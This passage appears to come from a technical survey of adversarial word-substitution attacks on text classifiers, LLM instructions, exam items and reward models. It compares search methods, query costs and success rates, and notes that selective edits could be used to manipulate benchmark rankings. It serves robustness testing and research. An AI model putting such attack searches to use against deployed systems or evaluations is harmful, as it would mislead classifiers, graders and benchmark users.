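calls. A full greedy search tests every unchanged word again in each round and takes

$$Q_{\text{full}} = 1 + T\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(W-j).$$

For six edits to a 40-word prompt with ten substitutes per word, the ranked search makes at least 101 calls: one for the original, 40 for the ranking and 60 for the substitutes. Each word it rejects adds ten calls, up to a maximum total of 441. The full search makes 400 calls in the first round, 390 in the second and so on down to 350 in the sixth, for a total of 2,251 including the one for the original.

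Wider searches keep several versions of the text at once. *Beam search* keeps the best $b$ versions after each round and tries every further edit to each of them. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90, and replacing word A lowers it to 0.70, word B to 0.74 and word C to 0.75. Full greedy search keeps A. Replacing B as well then gives 0.60, and replacing C instead of B gives 0.61, so the answer doesn't change after two edits. Replacing B and C together would give 0.44. A beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first round, so it finds this pair in the second.

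A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of versions. In each round, it replaces one random word in each version with the most damaging substitute and creates new versions by mixing the words of two successful ones. *Particle swarm optimisation* tries substitutes at every position, then mixes each version with the best ones found so far. Yoo and colleagues ran both with 60 versions and at most 20 rounds.

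| Search | Calls grow in proportion to | Calls for the 40-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | $WT$ | 101 |
| Full greedy | $W^2T$ | 2,251 |
| Genetic algorithm | rounds × versions × $T$ | up to about 12,000 |
| Beam search, width 8 | $bW^2T$ | 15,201 |
| Particle swarm | rounds × versions × $WT$ | up to about 480,000 |

If the text is twice as long and needs twice as many edits, the ranked search takes about twice as many calls and the full search about four times as many.

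Beam search needs far fewer calls if it also follows a fixed order of words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that ranks the words first, then adds one modification to each retained version at each level of the search. With eight versions and ten substitutes, six edits to the 40-word prompt would take about 451 calls. Unusually, BeamAttack keeps searching after its first success until it has found a set number of successful texts, then returns the one most similar to the original.

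Ranking the words can also take fewer calls. *Binary Select*, which *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* uses as a baseline, removes each half of the text in turn and continues with the half whose removal hurts the classifier more. For a 40-word prompt, it reaches a single word in about 12 calls, while deletion takes 40. However, it can miss an important word in a half that otherwise matters little. The 2025 method splits the text into $N$ parts instead of two, and a larger $N$ makes the search more thorough but uses more calls. These searches save the most calls when one or two edits are enough. Finding six words by restarting Binary Select each time would take about 72 calls, more than ranking all 40 by deletion.

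### Removing edits after the first success

Once the label has flipped, some of the earlier edits may no longer be necessary. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) therefore put the original words back one at a time, keeping each one if the model still misclassifies the text.

TAMPERS, the attack from Zhao and colleagues, also looks for new substitutes for the words that stay changed. It works in two steps.

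The attack first tests every candidate for every word in the original text and ranks the words by the largest drop in probability any of its candidates causes. This is the PWWS ranking without the saliency weight. The attack then inserts the best substitutes in that order until the label flips, say after six words.

Next, TAMPERS restores the least important of the six words and runs a genetic algorithm on the substitutes for the other five. With ten candidates per word, there are 100,000 combinations, compared with about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$ edited versions of the whole 40-word prompt. The algorithm runs for up to 100 rounds, with ten versions in each. The best two pass unchanged into the next round, and mixtures of the best five fill the other places, with an occasional random substitute. If the search finds a version that fools the model, TAMPERS restores the next word and searches again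 over the remaining four. It stops when a search fails and returns the last successful text.

Zhao and colleagues compared the share of words changed in attacks on BERT.

| Data | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 8.7% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 10.6% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Short film reviews | 18.7% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| SST-2 | 17.2% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 10.1% |

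On IMDB reviews, which averaged 225 words, TAMPERS changed about five words per review, compared with 11 for PWWS and 20 for TextFooler. It also had the highest success rate of the four methods compared, at 99.6%. Some of the improvement may come from its candidate words, which it draws from WordNet and HowNet combined. Zhao and colleagues give no figures for the first step alone, so it is unclear how much the restoring step contributes.

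Fewer edits didn't always make the text more similar to the original. On Yelp, TAMPERS changed fewer words than BERT-Attack but scored slightly lower on similarity (89.1% versus 89.7%). The genetic algorithm selects only for damage to the model's prediction, not for similarity, so the few remaining edits can be drastic. In one IMDB review, "a masterful production" becomes "a tyrannical preparation".

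TAMPERS took 98 seconds per IMDB review, while genetic and particle swarm attacks on the whole text took 2,477 and 1,495 seconds. It still needs many calls, because the genetic algorithm starts from scratch after each restored word. Each run can take up to about 1,000 calls, and the last run usually reaches its limit because it fails. TAMPERS can also stop too early because it restores words in a fixed order. If restoring the sixth word fails, it never checks whether it could have restored the fifth instead.

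### How close greedy search comes to the best edits

Lei and colleagues show that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard by rewriting the *subset sum* problem, which is known to be hard, as a word substitution task. The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. The corresponding text has three words with embeddings 3, 5 and 8, and each word has a single substitute with embedding 0. The model's score depends on how close the sum of the embeddings is to 11. The best edit replaces the second word, which leaves 3 + 8 = 11 and shows that the target can be reached. A method that could always find the best edits quickly could therefore solve every subset sum problem quickly, which no known method can do. The result concerns the worst case, so the best edits to a particular text may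 still be easy to find.

Greedy search has a guarantee if the edits have diminishing returns. Let $g(S)$ be the largest gain, meaning the largest fall in the attack loss, that the search can achieve by changing only words in the set $S$. This function is *monotone*: permission to change another word can't reduce the gain, because the search may leave that word alone. It is *submodular* if, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and every word $w$ outside $B$,

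$$g(A \cup \{w\}) - g(A) \ \ge\ g(B \cup \{w\}) - g(B).$$

Under submodularity, replacing a word adds less when the search has already changed other words. Suppose replacing "gripping" alone lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.20, replacing "honest" alone lowers it by 0.15, and replacing both lowers it by 0.30. Replacing "honest" then adds only 0.10 after "gripping", less than the 0.15 it adds alone, as submodularity requires. If replacing both lowered the probability by 0.45, "honest" would add 0.25 after "gripping", which would violate submodularity.

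The guarantee follows from an argument about the remaining gap. Let $g^*$ be the best gain possible with $m$ edits. At any point, adding all the words of the best set would close the gap between the current gain and $g^*$. With diminishing returns, at least one of those $m$ words must close at least $1/m$ of the gap by itself. Greedy search picks the word that adds the most, so each round leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ rounds,

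$$g_{\text{greedy}} \ \ge\ \Big[1 - \Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)^m\Big] g^* \ \ge\ \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) g^* \approx 0.632\, g^*.$$

Even when this holds, the attack may fail. If the best six edits would lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.35, the bound guarantees only that greedy search will lower it by at least about 0.35, to 0.55. At that probability, a two-class model would still answer correctly.

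### When the guarantee applies

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a CNN with no dropout (random switching-off of units), no softmax layer and no negative output weights. Its windows, the short runs of words that it reads together, must not overlap, and the search may only use substitutes that raise the response of every filter. The second is a recurrent network that stores only one number as it reads and has positive weights and a concave activation function that never decreases.

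These conditions exclude most classifiers in use, including BERT. The common activation function ReLU is convex, and tanh is concave only for positive inputs. The models in the experiments didn't satisfy the conditions either, because the LSTM had 512 hidden units and the CNN ran with 5% dropout during the attack.

The softmax layer can turn constant returns into increasing ones. Suppose two edits each lower the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, regardless of whether the other has been made. If the probability starts at 0.90, the first edit lowers it by 0.13 and the second by 0.22. The gain is therefore submodular in log-odds but not in probability. In a two-class model, greedy search picks the same edits on either scale, so the guarantee could still hold for the log-odds.

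The bound doesn't cover ranked greedy search, even for a network that satisfies the conditions. The proof assumes the search chooses the word with the largest remaining gain in every round, but a fixed order doesn't account for how earlier edits have changed the gains. Suppose editing word A or word B alone lowers the loss by 0.20, but editing both lowers it by only 0.21 because they give the model much the same information. Editing word C always lowers it by another 0.15. With a budget of two edits, full greedy search picks A and C for a gain of 0.35. A search that ranks words by their separate effects picks A and B for a gain of 0.21, which is 60% of the best result. For two edits, the bound guarantees at least 75%. The acceptance test doesn't prevent this, because editing B after A still lowers the loss slightly. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them departs further from the bound's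 assumptions, because it doesn't measure the effect of substitutes.

A smaller mismatch with full greedy search is that the function $g(S)$ allows the best combination of substitutes for all the words in $S$, while the usual program keeps each earlier substitute unchanged. This makes no difference in the one-number recurrent network, because the best substitute for a word does not depend on the others. In the CNN, a different substitute may become better once other words have changed.

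A search that changes one word at a time can completely miss edits that strengthen one another. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) shows this outside text, in an attack on systems that write a program from a few examples of inputs and outputs. The attack corrupts some of those examples. On tasks where one corruption was never enough and two were allowed, exhaustive search succeeded and greedy search failed, because the first corruption seemed to have no effect. A beam search of width 32 matched exhaustive search in every comparison. Classifiers react differently to synonyms than these systems do to corrupted examples, but the acceptance test would have the same problem with any edit that helps only in combination with others.

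Changing several words at once is a way around this. Lei and colleagues use the gradient to pick five words and test combinations of their substitutes together. With at most 20% of words changed, their search made the CNN misclassify 55.9% of Yelp reviews and 45.3% of emails. A greedy search that changed one word at a time achieved 45.0% and 24.9%, and took longer. They attribute part of the difference to dropout, which makes the effect of a single edit hard to tell from noise. But with ten substitutes for each of five words, one round has to test 161,051 versions, so the approach is practical only when the filters leave few substitutes.

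### Comparing searches on the same candidates

Changing the filters alone can alter an attack's success rate, so Yoo and colleagues compared ten search methods on identical candidates and filters. They attacked BERT and an LSTM and reported results for 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of substitutes. They used 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 short film reviews. No search could change the same word twice or edit stop words, and they set no query budget.

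The filters differed between the three sources of substitutes, though all required a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word. Substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings also needed a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares texts by matching their words in context. HowNet substitutes needed only the BERTScore, and WordNet substitutes instead needed a score of at least 0.9 from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Results in the same column are therefore comparable, but differences between columns reflect the filters as well as the substitutes.

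The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of calls per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranked, gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Ranked, unknown token | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Ranked, PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
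| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

With WordNet, ranking the words raised the success rate by only 1.4 points over random order, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and nearly doubled the number of calls. With HowNet, it raised the rate by 20 points.

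The similarity floor probably explains much of this contrast. With no limit on calls, a search in random order also eventually reaches the influential words, unless earlier edits have used up the permitted change. HowNet offers many more candidates, so the random search can make many unhelpful edits before it reaches those words. On the texts that every method could attack, the random search changed 7.5% of the words with HowNet substitutes, compared with 4.7% for the ranked search. Yoo and colleagues didn't test this explanation by varying the floor.

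Wider searches found more adversarial texts but took many more calls. With WordNet, full greedy search took about six times as many calls as the ranked search and gained 7.9 points. Beam search took 42 times as many and gained 12 points, and particle swarm took 125 times as many and gained almost 20. The average call counts leave out failed attacks, so succeeding on harder texts can also raise a method's average.

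The particle swarm's advantage was much smaller elsewhere. With one extreme case excluded, it made 6.3 times as many calls on average as a beam of width 8, for a success rate only 1.2% higher. It also changed more words. On Yelp with WordNet, it changed 9.7% of them, while beam search changed 4.5%. The genetic algorithm made more calls than the beam of width 8 in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one.

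PWWS was usually better than the simpler rankings, but in eight combinations it took more calls than full greedy search, which was 2.5% more successful on average. PWWS did beat full greedy search on Yelp with HowNet, 95.1% to 93.2%, so making the most damaging edit in each round can cause the search to fail where a less greedy order succeeds.

On short texts, full greedy search can be the better choice. For BERT on short film reviews with HowNet substitutes, ranking by unknown token succeeded on 53.6% of reviews, PWWS on 73.6% and full greedy search on 78.6%. PWWS took 205 calls and full greedy search took 214. A short review leaves room for very few edits, so testing real substitutes before choosing a word matters more. On SNLI with embedding substitutes, full greedy search took seven calls per success and the ranked search took 22, because the filters had left so few candidates that testing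 them all took fewer calls than scoring every word.

Yoo and colleagues also counted successes under different query budgets. On Yelp and film reviews, ranked searches did well with few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long inputs or limited time, and beam search for texts of one or two sentences.

They suggest that attacks on BERT-like models may be approximately submodular. Beam search's small advantage over full greedy search in most combinations is consistent with that. However, on Yelp with WordNet, the particle swarm's success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than full greedy search's, so the greedy search missed damaging combinations of word substitutions in some texts.

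### Whether these tests need a search at all

Berger and colleagues object that the tests are too easy and the filters too strict to compare searches. They repeated the attacks on BERT with embedding substitutes, using short film reviews and SNLI. With a minimum word similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours before the other filters are applied. At that rate, a 40-word prompt would have about 29 candidates, instead of the 400 in the calculations above.

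With so few candidates, simple rules did fairly well. An attack that visited words in random order and inserted the permitted substitute farthest from the original succeeded on 12.3% of film reviews with about five model calls. Ranked search with unknown tokens succeeded on 17.8% with 30 calls, full greedy search on 20.6% with 35, and the particle swarm on 22.0% with 2,456. An attack that estimated gradients from model calls did no better than full greedy search.

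They then removed the filters and allowed any of the 50 nearest neighbours. Nearly every search method succeeded on almost all the film reviews, and the farthest-neighbour rule succeeded on 78.3% with 11 calls. Picking a random neighbour for each word succeeded on 68.3%, but it changed half the words in the reviews where it succeeded. Nothing checked whether the altered reviews kept their meaning, so the result is weak evidence of how many valid adversarial prompts exist.

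The objection is convincing for the strict embedding setting, because a better search has little to find if hardly any text has a permitted edit that flips the label. Still, full greedy search had a success rate of 20.6%, compared with 11.5% for single random substitutes. The objection doesn't extend to larger candidate sets. On the same kind of film reviews with HowNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues found a success rate of 48.8% for random order and 81.2% for a beam of width 8, although their random-order search tried every substitute for each word. How much a search helps therefore depends on how many candidates the filters leave.

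### Word orders that change during the attack

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, give one reason ranked searches fall behind, which is that deleting a word can change the ranking of the others. They ranked the words of a text, deleted the least important one and ranked the rest again, calling a word *unstable* if its place in the ranking changed. Across an LSTM, a CNN and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), 45.5% of the words in short film reviews and 72.4% in Yelp reviews were unstable.

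These percentages overstate the problem. If one word drops from third to tenth place, the seven words it passes each move up one place and count as unstable too. Zhan and colleagues find that unstable words form fairly short runs in the ranking, about ten words long on Yelp, which suggests that words mostly change places with others of similar importance. A ranking can still identify the most influential part of a text, but small differences between scores mean little.

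PARSE keeps the stable words in order and treats each run of unstable words as a block, choosing the substitutions in it together. It can also keep several versions, as beam search does. The table gives results for a CNN on 500 Yelp reviews, all with the same HowNet candidates.

| Search | Success rate | Average calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.0% | 252 | 1.0 hours |
| Ranked, unknown token | 91.8% | 221 | 0.4 hours |
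| PARSE, one version | 93.2% | 378 | 0.4 hours |
| PARSE, eight versions | 96.8% | 1,065 | 1.6 hours |
| Full greedy | 96.4% | 3,327 | 7.6 hours |
| Beam, width 8 | 97.8% | 18,327 | 58.7 hours |
| Particle swarm | 98.5% | 51,341 | 111.8 hours |

PARSE with eight versions matched full greedy search while making about a third as many calls. Against an LSTM on short film reviews, keeping eight versions without blocks raised the success rate of the ranked search from 72.5% to 77.2%, and adding the blocks raised it to 80.4%. PARSE made too few calls to have tested every combination of substitutes in blocks of about ten words, so the program probably tests fewer combinations than the written description implies.

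### Newer comparisons and hidden costs

Enhos and colleagues reduce the number of model queries by building a dictionary of damaging substitutions in advance. They attack many IMDB reviews and record which substitutions flip the label. They score each substitution by how much it affects the model's confidence, how often it succeeded and how much it changes the text. A new attack tries at most 30 entries, starting with the highest-scoring, and then removes unnecessary edits.

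Against BERT on IMDB, this attack succeeded on 99.7% of reviews with an average of 27 calls. In the same comparison, TextFooler succeeded on 99.0% with 107 calls, PWWS on 97.4% with 1,439 and a particle swarm attack on 100% with 104,624. Each attack kept its own substitutes and settings, so the differences don't come from the search alone.

The average of 107 calls for TextFooler is surprisingly low. Jin and colleagues reported 1,134 calls on IMDB, where their texts averaged 215 words and the deletion ranking alone needed one call per word. The difference probably comes from a different ranking, shorter texts or another way of counting calls.

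The 27 calls also exclude those needed to build the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues estimate that a full dictionary for IMDB requires scores for about 250,000 pairs of words. If each pair took only one call, the attack would have to be run on about 3,200 reviews before it used fewer calls in total than TextFooler, but on fewer than 200 before it used fewer than PWWS. The dictionary can be built without calling the target model. With a dictionary built on a similar model, the attack still succeeded on 99.3% of reviews with 30 calls to the target. This could keep the attack within a small query budget, although so far it works only for positive and negative sentiment.

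## Results on large language models

Most of the searches so far attacked classifiers, which return one of a few labels with its probability. A large language model writes text, so a tester has to decide how to turn its reply into an attack loss. The tester must also choose whether to edit a single item in the prompt, such as one exam question, or the instruction that many items share.

### Attack losses for items, instructions and reward models

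For a multiple-choice question, the loss is much the same as for a classifier. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, take the raw scores $z_A, \dots, z_D$ that the model gives to the four answer letters and convert them into probabilities. The search then lowers

$$L(x') = \frac{e^{z_y(x')}}{\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_k(x')}},$$

where $y$ is the correct letter. The model has to reveal its scores for individual tokens, which many hosted models don't do.

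This loss ignores every token except the four letters. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.24, the other three letters 0.06 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.70. The loss is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, although the model probably won't start its reply with a letter. Dubrovsky and colleagues let the model write only one token and count any reply without a valid letter as wrong. An edit can therefore cause an error by disturbing the format of the answer. One edit they describe changes the cue "Answer:" to "note", which could easily do this.

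For an instruction, the loss is the accuracy over a batch of items, so it needs only final answers but is subject to sampling noise. Papers usually report the result as a *performance drop rate*,

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{A(P')}{A(P)},$$

where $A(P)$ is the accuracy with the original instruction and $A(P')$ the accuracy with the edited one. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points but a PDR of 25%. The rate is negative if the edit helps the model. It also makes small changes look large when the model was doing badly to begin with, since a fall from 10% to 5% is a PDR of 50%.

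A *reward model* scores the responses of other models, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. A test item consists of a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$. The natural attack loss is the margin between their scores,

$$L(x') = r(x', y_w) - r(x', y_l),$$

and the reward model errs when the margin falls below zero. An edit to the prompt that lowers both scores by the same amount achieves nothing.

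Researchers have also used automated searches to test whether models keep refusing harmful requests, rather than whether they answer ordinary prompts correctly. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, searches for injected instructions that mislead a model acting as a judge, so the results provide little evidence about synonym edits.

### PromptBench in 2023

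PromptBench, which Zhu and colleagues released in 2023 and later renamed PromptRobust, was an early large test of instructions found by search. It covers 13 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. The instructions either describe the task or give the model a role, and each kind comes with and without three worked examples, which makes four types. Zhu and colleagues attacked the three best instructions of each type with seven methods, producing 84 adversarial prompts for each pair of a model and a dataset.

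The two word-level attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, did the most damage, with average PDRs of 31% and 33%. Two attacks that introduce typos reached 17% and 21%. (The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, but its results don't support that figure.) Adding irrelevant text to the end of the instruction gave an average PDR of 11% to 12%, and using instructions translated into English from six other languages gave 22%. The word and typo attacks search for damaging edits, while the others use fixed phrases, random strings or prepared translations, so part of the gap comes from the search rather than the type of edit.

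The drops varied widely around these averages. For TextFooler, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, slightly more than the average drop. The drop also depended on the task, ranging from 15% on one translation dataset to 50% on QNLI, where the model must judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

The models differed even more. The table gives the average PDR across all seven attacks.

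| Model | Average PDR |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 69% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 18% |
| Flan-T5-large | 13% |
| UL2 | 8% |
| GPT-4 (not searched) | 8% |

Many of Vicuna's errors were probably failures to answer either "positive" or "negative", although it could also have confused the two labels. Under attack, it lost 83% of its accuracy on the film-review sentences in SST-2, which left it with at most 17% right, whereas guessing would get about 50%. Three other models did so badly on unedited prompts that Zhu and colleagues dropped them before the attacks.

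The instruction mattered less when the prompt included worked examples. The average PDR was 33% to 34% without examples and 21% with three, probably because a model that has seen three labeled reviews can infer the task even when the instruction is unclear.

Finding each adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the data on average, or roughly 87,000 model calls per prompt for the benchmark's 872 SST-2 sentences. Zhu and colleagues considered this too expensive for GPT-4, so they tested it only on prompts they found by attacking ChatGPT.

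### Instructions on newer models

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, repeated this kind of search on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, and on Flan-T5 Large. They mainly studied defences but also report the damage to the unprotected models. They used six instructions without worked examples for each of three datasets: SST-2, QNLI and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The search could not change stop words or class names.

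In one example, TextFooler's synonyms turn "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" into "Estimating the emotion of the given text". Such edits had an average PDR of 17.4%, compared with 7.7% for DeepWordBug, which changes letters. Across the two attacks, Llama 3 lost 19.2% and Flan-T5 lost 5.9%.

The full greedy search ran until it had used its query budget, rather than stopping at a set level of damage. The printed algorithm has no acceptance test, and the last round may have only a few queries left to find a good edit. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the final instruction may be less damaging than one the search found earlier, in which case the reported drops would understate the largest ones it found.

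Both studies tested Flan-T5 Large, which allows a rough comparison. On CoLA, QNLI and SST-2, its average PDR was 18% in PromptRobust and 6% in the later tests. The PromptRobust figure covers five more attacks and includes prompts with worked examples, and the two studies also used different search methods. The same unchanged model can therefore look three times as fragile in one study as in another, so the lower drops of 2025 are not evidence that language models had become more robust.

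### Searches on single exam questions

Dubrovsky and colleagues attacked 285 individual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using three open models of similar size. After trying 17 attacks from the TextAttack software, they kept DeepWordBug and BAE, which takes substitutes from BERT, because these two seemed most likely to harm one model more than the others. A greedy search edited the question or the instruction but not the answer options. The table gives the results for BAE.

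| Attacked model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 5 and 6 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 8 and 9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 5 and 6 points |

The search removed between a fifth and a third of each model's correct answers. Character edits lowered accuracy less than the search did for Qwen (15 points) and Llama (8 points), and by the same amount for Mistral. Qwen started with the highest accuracy, but when it was the target, it ended eight points behind Llama.

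These results come from a search, so they are closer to the worst case than results from random rewrites would be. They still don't measure the worst case, because the search was greedy and the choice of BAE favoured selective attacks over damaging ones. The drops also include any questions whose meaning BAE changed. Dubrovsky and colleagues mention unusual words such as "altitude" in technical questions.

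### Greedy search guided by similarity

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Adaptive Greedy Binary Search (AGBS), which, despite its name, works quite differently from the greedy searches above. AGBS masks verbs and plural nouns in a question and uses BERT to generate up to 13,000 possible replacements, ranked by probability. It starts in the middle of the list and compares the edited text with the original. It moves towards more probable words if their similarity is below 0.80 and towards less probable words if it is above 0.80.

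AGBS makes these choices without using the target model. It searches for text at a certain distance from the original, then tests whether the model errs on the finished text. The edits are therefore not random, but they aren't chosen to cause errors either, so the results don't estimate the worst case. Starting in the middle of the list also risks changing the question's meaning. BERT's 6,500th-ranked word for a missing verb is unlikely to be a synonym of the original, and a long question can score 0.80 even if one important word is wrong.

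Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, fell from 88.0% to 33.3%. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it fell from 55.3% to 43.5%.

There are several reasons to doubt these figures. Another table lists the same SVAMP results, 88.0% before the attack and 33.3% after, for GPT-3.5-turbo. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report only 47.5% accuracy for GPT-4o before any attack, while Gohari Sadr and colleagues measured 91.59% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues describe a sample of 300 questions, but 47.5% of 300 would mean 142.5 correct answers. The GSM8K accuracies in the main results are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a sample of 40, but a later GSM8K table includes figures such as 9.75%, which fit neither sample size. The low starting score may mean that the program failed to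 extract correct answers from the model's replies, which could also explain some of the drop.

### Reward models

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of change to the prompt, the responses or both, including paraphrases, typos, deleted words and extra quotation marks. They did not search for changes that would work against a particular model, and they expect targeted edits to do more damage.

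They counted how often the reward model still gave the better response the higher score. This measure is sensible because some of the changes make a text worse. Quotation marks around a response may justify a lower score, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher.

All types of reward model lost accuracy. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In the mathematics items, the better response always had its final answer in a box and the worse one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so the model had partly learned to reward the box.

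Paraphrasing, which is closer to synonym substitution, had a smaller effect. On a reward model that Wu and colleagues had trained in the standard way, it lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on ordinary chat, 6.6 on difficult chat, 4.9 on reasoning and 11.8 on safety questions. A greedy search over single words could lower accuracy further, since it would keep only the edits that reduce the margin, but the benchmark doesn't show how much further.

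### Whether edits transfer between models

If edits found on one model also worked on others, a tester could search on a small open model and use the results on an expensive one. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the most damaging instructions for each model. BERT-Attack prompts found on Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's performance by an average of 18%, and those found on UL2 lowered it by 15%. Prompts found on ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 5% and UL2's by 8%. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so many of the prompts had little effect on the second model or improved its performance.

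Such averages can be unstable. BERT-Attack prompts found on Flan-T5-large gave Vicuna an average PDR of −139%, which means its score more than doubled. The PDR can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit, so a few large negative values can outweigh all the others. For example, a model that scores 5% with the original instruction and 50% with the edited one has a PDR of −900%.

Weak transfer also means that GPT-4's PDR of 8%, compared with ChatGPT's 18%, is not good evidence that GPT-4 was unusually robust. GPT-4 was tested only on adversarial prompts found on ChatGPT, so it is fairer to compare it with other models that received such prompts. Averaged over the seven attacks, these prompts lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by about 3% and UL2 by about 2%, both smaller drops than GPT-4's.

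The results were similar for single exam questions. When Dubrovsky and colleagues attacked one model, the other two lost between about a third and a half as many points as the attacked model did. Some of this loss may come from a shared weakness to certain wordings, and some from edits that damaged the questions, which would make any model more likely to get them wrong. The scores alone can't separate the two explanations, but people could answer the edited questions to check whether the correct answers are still the same.

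Dubrovsky and colleagues also looked for edits that do not transfer, accepting an edited question only if the target model got it wrong and the other two got it right. When they used BAE to target Mistral, Mistral's accuracy fell by 13 points, Qwen's stayed the same and Llama's rose by two points. The other models' stability is expected, because the constraint favors edits they answer correctly. But the result shows that there are enough such edits to lower one model's score on its own, which someone could exploit to change a ranking. Several of the larger effects in this experiment are unreliable because they compare scores on college chemistry questions after the attack with scores on all subjects before it.

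A tester who wants to know how a particular model behaves therefore has to run the search on that model. Edits found on other models are useful first candidates, but a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to different edits.

### Model size and sensitivity

There are reasons to expect larger models to be less sensitive to wording. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses the problem with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point. Applied to the margin $m(x)$ between the score of the correct answer and that of its closest competitor, the first-order version is

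$$m(x') \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot (x' - x),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ stand for the embeddings of the two prompts. The answer flips when the second term is negative and larger than the original margin. A more capable model may start with larger margins, or it may have learned to represent two phrasings in nearly the same way, which makes the second term smaller. The approximation is rough for word substitution, because a synonym's embedding can lie far from that of the original word.

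Larger models might also be more sensitive to word changes. A model that picks up fine distinctions between words may react to a difference that a weaker model misses, and sometimes that difference in meaning is real. Weak models also have fewer correct answers to lose. On a four-option exam, a model that starts at 45% accuracy is only 20 points above guessing.

Larger models were slightly more robust in most measurements. Zhu and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and found that larger versions were usually more robust. Romanou and colleagues used fixed edits, such as typos and deleted stop words, and found average drops of 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points for the 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen 3. For Llama 3.1, the drops were 9.4 points at 8B and 7.1 at 70B.

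Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive. BAE lowered the accuracy of the 11B version of Llama 3.2 by 17 points, the 3B version by eight and the 1B version by three. However, the search targeted the 11B model, and the other two were only given the questions edited for that attack. When the search targeted the 3B model, it also lost 17 points, about as many as the 11B model. The Qwen results are inconclusive because the paper gives two different accuracies for Qwen2-7B, 52% and 69%, under what seems to be the same attack.

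Training may matter more than size. In PromptRobust, Flan-T5-large (0.8 billion parameters) lost 13%, while Vicuna (13 billion) lost 69%. Flan-T5 was trained on many tasks written as instructions, including some of the benchmark's datasets, such as SST-2. It may therefore recognise a task from the item alone and depend less on the instruction. In the Llama 2 tests, the chat versions were also generally more robust than the base models.

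### Evidence on current models

The newest models with relevant published results are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Romanou and colleagues tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. For each group of edits, they took the type that lowered the score most on each benchmark and averaged the drops. The table shows some of these averages in percentage points.

| Model | Typos, spacing and deleted stop words | Paraphrases |
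|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

The commercial models were about as sensitive as the open ones to damaged spelling and spacing. Most models handled paraphrases well, but GPT-5 did not. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

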